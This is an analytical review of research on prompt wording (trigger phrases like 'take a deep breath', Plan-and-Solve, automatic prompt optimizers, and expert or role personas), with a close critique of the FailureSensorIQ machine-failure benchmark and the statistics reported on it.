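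The most famous run used PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction training, as the scorer and an instruction-trained version of the same model as the optimizer. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.5% of the training sample right. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at step 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. At step 107 the optimizer wrote "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which became popular advice. It scored 80.2% on the 1,319 test questions, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step".

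The mention of a breath probably has nothing to do with the accuracy. A different optimizer found "Break this down", which scored 79.9% on the same questions, and a third found a sentence about "a little bit of arithmetic" that scored 78.5%. Other wordings scored much lower. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, even though it combines the meanings of "Let's solve the problem together" and "Let's think step by step".

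The feedback was important to the result. When the team asked for 50 phrases at once on GSM8K, giving only the starting phrase and its score, none of them scored higher than the starting phrase.

Yang and colleagues reported the phrase with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the selection effect inflates their numbers too. The effect is much weaker than on 100 medical questions. At 80% accuracy on 1,319 questions, the sampling error is 1.1 points, so the best of 20 equally good phrases would look about 2 points better than it was. The reported phrase beat the plain one by 8.4 points. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, the program optimized on at most 50 questions per task, and training scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores.

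A second scorer, text-bison, is a PaLM 2 model with instruction training. The table shows GSM8K test accuracy for both.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| The plain trigger phrase | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| APE's phrase | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Best phrase from OPRO | 80.2% | 68.5% |

The choice of phrase changed PaLM 2-L's accuracy by as much as 46 points. text-bison's accuracy varied by only 12 points, and its best phrase was the plain "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", placed after the question. A long paragraph of advice that GPT-4 wrote as an optimizer for text-bison scored lower, at 62.7%. Instruction training seems to make a model less dependent on wording. On PaLM 2-L, APE's phrase scored 13 points below the plain step-by-step phrase, a much larger difference than its gain on text-davinci-002.

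The deep-breath phrase carried over to other arithmetic questions on PaLM 2-L, the model it came from. It scored 95.3% on MultiArith, compared with 85.7% for the plain phrase, and 54.3% on a set of algebra questions, compared with 44.9%.

### Plan-and-Solve

Some researchers continued to write phrases by hand, starting from the mistakes that models made. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the plain phrase on 100 GSM8K problems with text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002. The model got 46 wrong. It misunderstood 27, skipped a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7.

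The first phrase, PS, was meant to stop the skipped steps. It tells the model to understand the problem, "devise a plan", then carry it out step by step. A longer version, PS+, also tells it to list the variables and their numbers, calculate the intermediate results and pay attention to the arithmetic. On average over six sets of math questions, the plain phrase scored 70.4%, PS 72.9% and PS+ 76.7%. A few-shot prompt with eight worked examples scored 77.6%, only slightly more than PS+. On the 100 problems, PS+ cut the skipped steps from 12 to 7 and the miscalculations from 7 to 5, but the model still misunderstood 27 problems.

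For PS+, however, the team tried up to four wordings per math set and reported the best for each. On AddSub, the best wording used "a plan" and scored 92.2%, while one with "a complete plan" scored 87.8%. On MultiArith, the "complete plan" wording did better, with 91.8% against 88.3%. The team selected the wordings on the same questions used to compute the averages, which raises those averages.

The team published all its attempts, so we can check how much the results benefit from picking the best wording for each set. One detailed wording appears in the lists for five of the six math sets. It averages 81.9% on those five, compared with 76.7% for the plain phrase and 82.7% for the best wording on each set. Using a single wording therefore keeps about 5 of the 6 points gained. PS+ probably did improve the accuracy of text-davinci-003, but Wang and colleagues got a much larger gain from self-consistency,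 which takes a vote over ten answers per question. On GSM8K, voting raised the plain phrase from 56.4% to 70.7%, and PS+ with the same voting got 73.7%.

### Better wording or more information

PS+ for arithmetic gives general advice on solving word problems. The team's phrases for Coin Flip, the task of tracking whether a coin is still heads up, became specific to the task. Asking for a complete plan scored 70.6%, compared with 96.8% for "Let's think step by step". A similar phrase with a reminder to distinguish heads from tails scored 84.0%. Telling the model to ask at every step whether the person flips the coin, and what state the coin is now in, raised accuracy to 94.2%, and two more rewrites raised it to 99.6%. By then the prompt contained the procedure for solving the task, so it was useless for other tasks and no longer a trigger phrase in the sense that made "Let's think step by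 step" attractive.

Automatic searches also produced task-specific instructions. On GSM8K, whose word problems are a familiar format for the model, OPRO's best phrases for PaLM 2-L were short and general, and the gains came from wording. On Big-Bench Hard, its prompts often described a method. One task asks when a person could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day. The best prompt for text-bison, which scored 80.4%, gave instructions to find the periods when the person's whereabouts were unknown and rule out any when the place was closed. A prompt from another optimizer, with only an instruction to identify the best time slot, scored 53.6%.

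More recent optimizers are designed to find this sort of information. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop, in which GPT-4o-mini both answers the questions and revises the prompt. The program runs a starting prompt on training examples and collects the ones the model gets wrong. It shows the model these errors with the current prompt and asks what went wrong and how to revise the instructions. It uses a separate validation set to choose which revision to keep, and stops after three rounds. Separating the two sets reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it. With 100 examples in total, the validation set has 50, and a score of 50% on it has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

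*GEPA* (2025) introduced an optimizer that also has a language model reflect on trial and error and write down general rules. The optimizer beat MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimizer, by 12 points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. It also beat reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, by an average of 6% over six tasks.

Two papers looked at what the optimized prompts contain. *GFlowPO* (2026) compares its prompts with short human-written ones and finds that its prompts state rules the human versions left implicit, including decision criteria and reasoning procedures. *APO-DD* (2026) optimizes a prompt for working out which message replies to which in chat logs where several conversations overlap. The starting prompt briefly described the task, while the optimized one had detailed rules, examples and a decision procedure, such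 as checking whether two speakers had interacted before.

These prompts change so many things at once that nobody can confidently attribute the gain to any one of them. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) tries to separate the effects by classifying the edits made by several optimizers and adjusting for the kind of task. It finds that the same family of edits can help on one kind of task and fail on another. The analysis is observational, so it can show which edits go with better scores but is weaker evidence about what caused those scores. From the individual cases, I think wording matters most in models with little instruction training, and added information accounts for most of the large gains since.

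### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt should also help other models if it works by giving useful information about the task, but not if it relies on a quirk of one model. In an early test in 2022, instructions that APE found for text-davinci-002 did much worse on the original GPT-3, and vice versa. Some of the best prompts for GPT-3 looked odd to people but beat the human-written instructions on that model.

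Tests from 2026 gave mixed results on whether a prompt optimized for one model helps another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized a system prompt for each of 11 models and tried every prompt on every other model, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, a borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and left about 90% of answers unchanged. *APO-DD* tried prompts optimized for Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma-4-12B without changes. The version with the detailed task instruction matched or beat the short starting prompt in every setup. Another version, which had consistently helped Qwen, mostly did worse than the starting prompt.

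Prompts transfer best between models on tasks where the prompt can tell the model something useful. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested the best prompt for each of seven models on other models, using the same chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the models with significant gains, and a prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. The benchmark chose each prompt by its score in a single run on the test puzzles, so some of the prompts may work less well on other puzzles.

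*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports something similar for questions about images, including medical scans. Prompts that the paper's method optimized on three older models scored between 71.5% and 73.1% on Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over eight benchmarks. They beat a prompt that a rival optimizer had tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 70.3%. But the paper's method scored 75.0% when it tuned a prompt on Qwen3.5-4B itself, so the prompts from older models were 1.9 to 3.5 points worse.

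## Reasoning "as a reliability engineer" about machine failures

In *FailureSensorIQ*, Constantinides, Patel and colleagues at IBM (2025) adapted two of the medical trigger phrases for questions about machine breakdowns. They built a set of questions to test whether language models understand which sensor readings reveal which failures, and tried five prompts on it. They also gave some of the questions to reliability engineers, who work out how equipment fails and how to catch failures early, so models told to reason as a reliability engineer can be compared with people who do that job.

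### Questions built from tables

Maintenance teams use tables that show which sensor measurements help to detect each way a machine can fail, called a failure mode. Each row is a failure mode and each column is a measurement. In a table for turbines, for example, a tick where the row for unbalance meets the column for power means that measuring power helps to detect unbalance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes such tables, and the IBM team used them for ten types of machine: electric motors, generators, steam turbines, aircraft-type and industrial gas turbines, pumps, compressors, piston engines, fans and power transformers.

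A program turned the tables into questions without using a language model. It put a machine and a failure, or a machine and a sensor, into one of about ten templates that experts had written for each type of question. The ticked options are the right answers, except in templates that ask for the irrelevant sensor or failure, where the unticked option is right.

The full set has 8,296 questions. The prompt comparison used the 2,667 that have a single right answer. Of these, 1,525 have five options, 389 have four, 266 have three and 487 have two, so random guessing would get about 27.5% right.

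An answer therefore counts as correct when it matches the ISO table, which is not always the same as sound engineering. The prompt can also mislead a model, because it asks for the "correct option(s)" without saying that there is only one. A model that names the right sensor and adds a second one gets no credit.

### A blocked fuel filter

One question asks which sensor can indicate a blocked fuel filter in a piston engine. The options are air flow, exhaust pressure, cylinder pressure, engine temperature and output power. The answer in the table is exhaust pressure. Constantinides and colleagues printed the replies of three models told to think step by step, and all three replies were wrong.

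OpenAI's reasoning model o1 inferred that a blocked filter lets less fuel into the cylinders, so the fuel burns badly and cylinder pressure falls. It chose cylinder pressure, then added output power, reasoning that an engine with less fuel produces less power.

Mistral Large also wrote a causal chain in which the engine would burn fuel inefficiently, output power would fall and exhaust pressure would rise. It chose exhaust pressure and output power, so its reply contained the right answer but scored nothing.

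Meta's Llama 3.3 70B considered the options one at a time instead of tracing the effects of the blockage. It rejected exhaust pressure as not directly affected by the blockage and output power as too general a sign, and chose cylinder pressure.

Constantinides and colleagues use this example to show how much deep reasoning matters for such questions, but it is weak evidence for that. o1 reasoned in more depth than Llama and still missed the listed sensor. Its chain is plausible engineering, since an engine starved of fuel does lose cylinder pressure and power. Mistral Large reached the listed sensor by a doubtful step, because an engine that burns less fuel would normally produce less exhaust, and the pressure would more likely fall than rise. Step-by-step reasoning can work out what a blocked filter does to an engine, but a model has to know or guess which of those effects the ISO committee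 ticked.

### Three triggers and a plan

The team inserted each trigger phrase into an instruction about which reasoning strategy to follow. The plain trigger was "Let me think step by step", and the expert trigger added "as a reliability engineer". The inductive trigger began "Let's use step by step inductive reasoning" and continued "given the domain specific nature of the question".

The expert trigger differs from the plain one only in its last four words, which name the profession. The inductive trigger nearly copies the phrase that tied for first place in the Danish medical screening, but replaces "medical" with "domain specific", which is vaguer because it doesn't name the domain. The fourth reasoning prompt is a version of Plan-and-Solve.

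The fuel-filter prompt also required a fixed reply format, with a field for step-by-step reasoning followed by one for the answer. The other triggers probably used the same format. If so, the model had to write out its reasoning whichever trigger it received, so the trigger's wording could make less difference.

The table shows accuracy on the 2,667 questions for five Llama models.

| Prompt | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
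|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.8% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| Plain trigger | 57.3% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 51.2% | 45.7% |
| Expert trigger | 57.0% | 53.1% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| Inductive trigger | 56.9% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 40.3% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 56.5% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 50.4% | 46.5% |

As a rough guide, the 95% margin for the difference between two independent scores near 50% on this many questions is about 2.7 points. A paired test would probably give a narrower margin, but the totals in the table are not enough to run one. Several questions can draw on the same row of the same ISO table, which widens the margin.

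Adding "as a reliability engineer" changed accuracy by −0.3 points on Llama 4 Maverick, +0.5 on Llama 4 Scout, −0.2 on Llama 3.1 405B, −0.2 on Llama 3.3 70B and −3.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. The average change on the four larger models was −0.05 points, which is effectively zero. Only the drop on Llama 3.1 8B was outside the margin of error.

The inductive trigger did worse than the plain trigger on four of the five models, changing accuracy by −0.4, +1.7, −2.4, −1.7 and −5.5 points, in the same order of models. The loss on the 8B model is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance even as the worst of ten comparisons. With the inductive trigger, that model scored only 0.2 points higher than with the direct prompt, so the extra wording cancelled nearly all the gain from step-by-step reasoning. Small models may be more easily distracted by extra instructions, but one 8B model is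 not enough to establish that.

These results come from one family of models and one dataset. A persona study of 27 tasks, covered in a later section with the other large controlled tests, also includes engineering results.

### Do reasoning prompts help consistently?

Constantinides and colleagues conclude that the plain trigger and Plan-and-Solve "consistently enhance model performance across scales". The table supports this for the three Llama 3 models but not for the two Llama 4 models.

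The plain trigger raised accuracy over the direct prompt by 9.5 points on Llama 3.3 70B, 5.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.3 on Llama 3.1 405B, all outside the margin. With the same trigger, accuracy rose 1.5 points on Llama 4 Maverick and fell 1.4 on Llama 4 Scout. Plan-and-Solve raised all five scores, but by only 0.6 points on Maverick and 1.5 on Scout. Across the 20 comparisons between a reasoning prompt and the direct prompt, the reasoning prompt scored higher in 18, and by more than 2.7 points in 9. None of those 9 involve Llama 4.

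The team also reports that medium-sized models of around 70 billion parameters gain most from good prompting, but this is based on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its score with the direct prompt was oddly low at 41.7%, less than two points above a model with about a ninth as many parameters. Part of its 9.5-point gain may come from fixing something that went wrong with the direct prompt.

Models trained to reason led the ranking, with o1 at 60.4% and o3-mini at 58.5% under the direct prompt. But reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score, since DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored 50.1%, below the non-reasoning models GPT-4.1 (53.5%) and Llama 3.1 405B (51.3%).

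None of these models is current. As of November 2025, the team's public *FailureSensorIQ leaderboard* had no model newer than mid-2025. Today's strongest models may score well above 60%, and the Llama results are weak evidence of how a trigger phrase would affect them.

### What real reliability engineers scored

The team gave 80 of the questions to five people, in two quizzes of 40. The first quiz asked for the irrelevant option and the second for the most relevant one. Four were reliability engineers, and the fifth was a data scientist who works with industrial data. They could answer "don't know" and had no access to the ISO documents.

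| Participant | Quiz 1 | Quiz 2 | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 55.6% | 64.9% | 7 |
| Engineer B | 66.7% | 65.7% | 6 |
| Engineer D | 57.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| Engineer E | not taken | 61.1% | 22 |
| Data scientist C | 20.6% | 43.2% | 9 |

The three engineers who took both quizzes averaged about 60%. The data scientist averaged 32%, not far above blind guessing. These percentages leave out the "don't know" answers. If those count as wrong, the three engineers got 135 of their 240 questions right, or 56%, and the data scientist got 23 of 80, or 29%.

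Real expertise therefore made a difference of nearly 30 points among people, while the words "as a reliability engineer" changed model scores by between −3.6 and +0.5 points. The human gap is uncertain, since there was only one non-specialist and a score on 80 questions has a standard error of about 5.5 points, but it is so much larger than the effect of the words that the uncertainty hardly matters. The phrase names a profession without supplying an engineer's knowledge of how machines fail. It could help if the model had that knowledge and was not using it, but there is no sign of this in the Llama results.

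The engineers also missed about four questions in ten, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would have scored about 60%, which o1 reached with a direct prompt. The comparison with o1 is loose because o1 had to answer all 2,667 questions. Agreement among the three engineers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If specialists disagree this much, some questions probably have more than one defensible answer, and the ISO tables determine the correct one by convention.

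The models' difficulties differed from the engineers'. Llama 4 Maverick scored 72% on questions that ask for the irrelevant option and 44% on those that ask for the relevant one, while the engineers averaged 60% on each kind.

o1's accuracy also varied by machine, from 48% on steam turbines to 71% on generators and industrial gas turbines. (The paper's main text puts electric motors lowest, at 43.6%, but the appendix and the leaderboard both give 68.8%, and only 68.8% is consistent with o1's overall score.) Constantinides and colleagues found a mild tendency for o1 to do better on machines with more papers on arXiv, which fits the idea that its accuracy is limited by knowledge.

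### Rewording the questions

The team then changed the questions without changing their meaning. A program shuffled the options and relabeled them from A, B, C to P, Q, R, and Llama 3.3 70B paraphrased the text. If a model knows that a certain sensor detects a certain failure, these changes should not affect whether it answers correctly.

o1 fell from 60.4% to 49.8%. The main text of the paper gives the second figure as 44.2%, but according to the appendix that is a different measure, the share of questions that o1 got right in both versions. The next table shows the effect on the five Llama models under the direct prompt, beside the effect of adding the profession to the plain trigger.

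| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Change from rewording | Change from "as a reliability engineer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.8% | 49.1% | −6.7 | −0.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.0% | 29.4% | −24.6 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.3% | 40.0% | −11.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 37.6% | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 25.4% | −14.7 | −3.6 |

Rewording lowered every Llama model's accuracy more than the expert trigger did, usually many times more. The paper describes the drop as universal, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 50.1% to 54.4%.

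On the reworded questions, o1 usually still picked the right sensor but more often picked a wrong one as well, which earns no credit. This explains most of its drop in accuracy. The share of replies containing the right option plus at least one wrong one rose from 11.2% on the original questions to 23.6% on the reworded ones, slightly more than accuracy fell.

Another variation added wrong options until every question had ten. o1 fell to 5.7%, and the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 10.7%. The paper treats this as a sign that models are fragile when they face many choices, but the scores look too low for that. o1 picked 3.7 options per question on average and included the right one 41% of the time, while picking that many at random would include it 37% of the time. Llama 4 Scout picked 7.8 options and included the right one 80% of the time, against 78% by chance. A model that answers 60%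 of the original questions correctly seems unlikely to lose nearly all of its knowledge when the list gets longer. Some of the added options may also have been right, or shuffling the options may have introduced errors into the answer key.

### One right option or several

The missing instruction to choose a single option affects more than o1. Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025) sorted the replies of several models by type in *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, a follow-up from IBM. Under a direct prompt, Ministral 8B gave the right option alone 26.4% of the time and the right option with others 41.1% of the time. For Granite 3.1 8B, one of IBM's own models, the figures were 24.1% and 40.5%. The rates for the right option alone are below blind guessing, as much because the models chose too many options as because they lacked knowledge of machines.

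Constantinides and colleagues found similar evidence in a test meant to measure uncertainty. They took the option with the highest probability instead of reading the model's reply, so every question got exactly one answer. Granite 3.3 8B scored 48.5% on the five types of machine in this test, up from about 27% on the same machines when it could list any number of options. Mistral Large rose from about 48% to 60.8%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from about 41% to 34.4%, so a forced choice doesn't help every model.

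The models struggled for a similar reason on questions with exactly two right answers. No model picked the exact pair more than 21% of the time, and the prompt did not tell them how many answers to pick.

This makes the gains from trigger phrases harder to interpret. Reasoning before answering may give a model a better understanding of the machine, or it may only make the model more likely to choose one option. The table of trigger results reports only accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

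### Looking things up

Searching for information should help if the models lack knowledge, but it improved only one of the five Llama models, Llama 4 Scout, and only slightly. The IBM team gave the models an agent that could search Wikipedia and arXiv while it worked on a question, and it made two or three searches per question. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 48.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 40.0% to 37.1%. The agent also produced more replies in an invalid format. The links between sensors and failures are in ISO documents, and an encyclopedia article on pumps is unlikely to list them.

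Retrieval works much better when it searches the right material. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, split the 2,667 questions at random into 2,133 for training and 534 for testing. Their retrieval method uses no language model to answer. It turns each option of a test question into a small question of its own, such as whether oil debris is relevant to a rotor winding fault in an electric motor. It then looks for the most similar options in the training questions, some of which were right and some wrong, and computes

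score = (average similarity to the two closest right options) − 0.75 × (average similarity to the two closest wrong options)

The method chose the option with the highest score. It answered 73.4% of the test questions correctly, 13 points above o1's score on the full set. Most of the similarity measure came from a small model that compares meanings, and a tenth came from matching words.

This result probably reflects how the questions were made more than how well retrieval works. A program built them from a limited number of table rows, so a random split is likely to put questions about the same failure in the same machine on both sides. The method then only has to find the near-duplicate. When the test questions were reworded, its accuracy fell to 27–29%.

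### Worked examples

Lin and colleagues tested few-shot prompts on a random 500 of the questions. Five examples with reasoning, picked and checked by experts, raised Llama 3.1 405B from 251 right answers to 313, Llama 3.1 70B from 249 to 303 and Llama 3.1 8B from 220 to 277. These gains of 11 to 12 points exceed the 95% margin of about 6 points for unpaired scores on 500 questions. Granite 3.1 8B gained only 9 questions. Five machine-written examples chosen for their similarity to the question did a little better than the expert examples, with 320 right answers compared with 298 for Mistral Large. Using up to 50 examples brought little further gain.

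In Damarla and Zhu's test, adding examples to the prompt made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, which scored 55.4% zero-shot and 54.5% few-shot. Of the 97 questions the model got right with only one of the two prompts, it got 51 right zero-shot and 46 few-shot, about the split expected by chance.

The prompts may explain the difference. Damarla and Zhu's zero-shot prompt told the model to return only the letter of the correct option. With the IBM prompt, the same model scored 38.7% on the full set. The examples in the IBM experiment may have helped partly by showing that the answer is a single option, which was already clear from Damarla and Zhu's prompt.

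Their prompt also opened by telling the model that it was "an industrial asset health monitoring assistant". The instruction about the answer changed at the same time, and it is a more likely cause of the 17-point difference than this persona. The 534 test questions are only a sample of the full set, but sampling chance accounts for only a few points.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters with further training, produced the highest score on the dataset. Damarla and Zhu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their 2,133 training questions, and accuracy on the 534 test questions rose from 55.4% to 88.0%. The two sets likely overlap, which would inflate the higher score. On reworded test questions, the fine-tuned model scored 41% to 43%, still much better than the untuned model, which scored about 15%, worse than random guessing.

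Lin and colleagues avoided the overlap in a different way. They had Mistral Large write new questions about 54 types of machine, and three language models voted on the answers. Mistral Large then explained each answer with one of the three trigger phrases, and the team kept the explanations that led to the agreed answer, about 6,000 training examples for each trigger. An automatic check of a sample found support in a trusted source for about 70% of the facts, so the training material contained many doubtful claims.

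The team fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each set. The table shows accuracy on the original 2,667 questions with whichever test prompt worked best.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain trigger | Set labeled "Expert" | Set labeled "Inductive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1% | 51.1% | 47.0% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 44.0% | 46.2% | 49.4% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 40.6% |

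This paper's list of triggers swaps the original's "Expert" and "Inductive" labels, so "Inductive" appears beside the reliability-engineer wording. The paper's description of the two styles fits the original labels, which suggests a mistake in the list, but the results don't show which phrase belongs to which column.

It makes little difference to the conclusion. Each of the three models did best with a different training set, and Lin and colleagues say there is no clear winner. Explanations written "as a reliability engineer" were not reliably better training material than ones written step by step.

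The gains from fine-tuning itself were large, between 11 and 23 points with the best training set, but some of them came from learning to pick only one option. With its best training set, Ministral 8B's share of replies that picked the right option along with others fell from 41.1% to 15.4%, while its share of single wrong answers rose from 18.9% to 29.1%. The reasoning in the training data helped two of the three models. When trained only on the answers, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.1 8B each did 5 points worse, but Ministral 8B did 8 points better.

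After fine-tuning, a direct prompt gave the best accuracy in six of the nine cases, and a trigger phrase did in the other three. Lin and colleagues also conclude that Llama 3.1 8B, with a best result of 51.1%, nearly matches Llama 3.1 405B, with 51.3%. They list the larger model's score as a step-by-step result, but in the first paper it is the direct score, and step-by-step reasoning gets 55.6%. The small model is therefore 4.5 points below the large model's score with a trigger phrase.

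### Searching for the right role

A third IBM project combined better instructions with a search for the best role. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (Gliozzo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes Agentics, a software framework that passes data to a model as labeled fields and requires the reply to follow a fixed structure. For FailureSensorIQ, the fields included the question, the options, the machine's name and the question type. The instructions stated that only one option is true and asked for an answer, a confidence score and an explanation. They did not assign an engineering role.

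With this prompt, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 41.7% to 50.7%, Mistral Large from 50.1% to 58.4%, and Llama 3.1 405B from 51.3% to 52.9%. Qwen3-8B rose from 45.9% to 60.2%, almost the same as o1. That gain may be overstated, since the leaderboard lists a baseline of 52.0% for Qwen3-8B, which would make the gain 8 points instead of 14. The scores also held up much better when the questions were reworded, dropping by about 2 points.

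The prompt changed so many things at once that the gains can't be attributed to any one of them. But Llama 3.3 70B scored within half a point of the 51.2% it reached with the plain trigger. Telling the model that there is one right answer and asking it to justify its choice helped about as much as "Let me think step by step" had.

Gliozzo and colleagues then ran an automatic OPRO-style search that rewrote the role, goal, expected-output description, task background and closing instruction. It scored candidate prompts on 500 questions separate from a 1,000-question test set. The winning prompt for Llama 3.3 70B assigned the role "Industrial Asset Diagnostician" and scored 54% on the test set.

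That is the best result for this model on the dataset without fine-tuning or worked examples, but it is only 3 points better than the plain trigger phrase, which is within the 95% margin of about 3.6 points for comparing a score on 1,000 questions with one on 2,667. The search also never tested the role separately from the goal and task description, which were much longer and told the model which relationships to analyze.

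The team separately tested how much each part of a prompt contributes, using a handwritten prompt for Llama 3.3 70B, apparently for grade-school math problems. With only the names of the input and output fields, the model got 5% right. Adding a description of the expected output raised accuracy to 66%, and adding all the other parts, including the role, raised it to 67%.

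## Early studies that found gains from assigned roles

Adding "as a reliability engineer" to a prompt made almost no difference to the larger Llama models, but many users assume that a role makes a model more accurate. Three studies from 2023 provided much of the evidence for that view. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave a chatbot its role through a short conversation. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked a model which answer it would choose if it were an expert in some subject. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had a model describe the ideal expert for each question and then answer as that expert.

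| Study | Models | Source of the persona | Compared with | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Vicuna | The researchers, plus a reply from the model | The bare question | Accuracy on 12 question sets |
| Salewski and colleagues | Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT | The name of the exam subject | Other experts, and neutral people such as "average student" | Accuracy on MMLU |
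| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, for each question | The bare question, and one fixed "expert" line | GPT-4's preference between two answers |

None of the three studies used a stronger model to write the persona, which would have made the comparison unfair. Many studies at the time tested too narrow a range of models. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that 15 tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which one.

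### A role set up as a conversation

Most role prompts put the role and the question in one message. Kong and colleagues thought a model would take on a role more fully if it first replied in character. Their procedure works like this:

1. The researchers write a role-setting message for the task. For arithmetic, it tells the model that it is "an excellent math teacher" and that the user is a student.
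2. They send this message alone and collect several replies. A typical one welcomes the student and offers help with math.
3. They pick the reply that seems most immersive and keep it for the whole question set.
4. For each question, they send the role message, the chosen reply and the question together. The model then continues a conversation in which it has apparently accepted the role.
5. A second request extracts the final answer, as in the original tests of "Let's think step by step".

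In one SVAMP question, Robin has 21 packages of gum and 45 packages of candy, with 9 pieces in each package, and the task is to find the number of candies. ChatGPT added the packages together and answered 594. With the trigger phrase, it calculated the gum and the candy separately, then added them and again answered 594. In the teacher role, it ignored the gum and gave the correct answer, 405.

The table shows results for the June 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) with greedy decoding. The second column shows whether the model wrote out reasoning when given only the question.

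| Question set | Reasoned unprompted | Question only | Trigger phrase | Role | Gain from role (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letters | no | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% | +60.4 |
| Coin Flip | no | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% | +34.2 |
| Shuffled Objects | no | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% | +29.0 |
| AQUA-RAT | yes | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% | +10.3 |
| SVAMP | yes | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% | +8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | yes | 74.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% | +2.7 |
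| AddSub | yes | 88.6% | 86.6% | 91.1% | +2.5 |
| GSM8K | yes | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% | +2.2 |
| Date Understanding | yes | 67.8% | 65.9% | 69.9% | +2.1 |
| StrategyQA | yes | 66.0% | 65.8% | 67.0% | +1.0 |
| SingleEq | yes | 98.2% | 96.9% | 98.0% | −0.2 |
| MultiArith | yes | 97.3% | 95.0% | 97.0% | −0.3 |

### The role as a hidden trigger

Kong and colleagues concluded that a role is an "implicit CoT trigger", meaning it makes the model reason step by step without being told to. They also argued that when the model would have reasoned anyway, a role can produce better reasoning than the trigger phrase does.

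The table supports the claim that a role can trigger reasoning. Assigning a role raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on the three sets where ChatGPT did not reason unprompted and by 3 points on the other nine. The trigger phrase raised accuracy by an average of 36 points on the same three sets and lowered it by about 1 point on the other nine.

The trigger is sometimes fairly easy to see. The role message for Shuffled Objects makes the model a recorder who will "fully record the whole process" of a gift exchange, which is close to an instruction to write out every step. The message for Last Letters describes a teacher showing students how to join the last letters of words, so it explains the task as well as assigning a role.

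The claim that a role improves the reasoning a model is already doing depends mostly on the results for AQUA-RAT and SVAMP. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 19 points on AQUA-RAT and 5 to 12 on SVAMP. The AQUA-RAT score is also the highest from four wordings that the team tested on those same questions. The simplest wording, which only told the model that it was a math teacher, scored 57.1%. With 254 questions, chance could explain its gain over the 53.5% baseline.

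Roles unrelated to math helped about as much as a mathematician role. A police officer and a farmer both scored 59.8% on AQUA-RAT, against 60.2% for the mathematician, and all three scored about 82% on SVAMP. Roles that described a bad student did lower the scores. A "math rookie" got 45.3% on AQUA-RAT, though its role message told the model that it always makes mistakes. These results are better explained by the model following instructions about how to behave than by the role unlocking a mathematician's knowledge.

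Kong and colleagues tested whether the longer prompt explained the gain. On Last Letters, the role message without a reply from the model scored 60.8%. Adding one of three generic replies offering help raised accuracy to between 69.4% and 75.6%, while the reply in character raised it to 84.2%. The generic replies were all longer than the reply in character, so length alone does not explain the gain. But the reply in character also repeated the task, unlike the generic ones, so the test cannot separate the effect of immersion in the role from the effect of stating the task twice.

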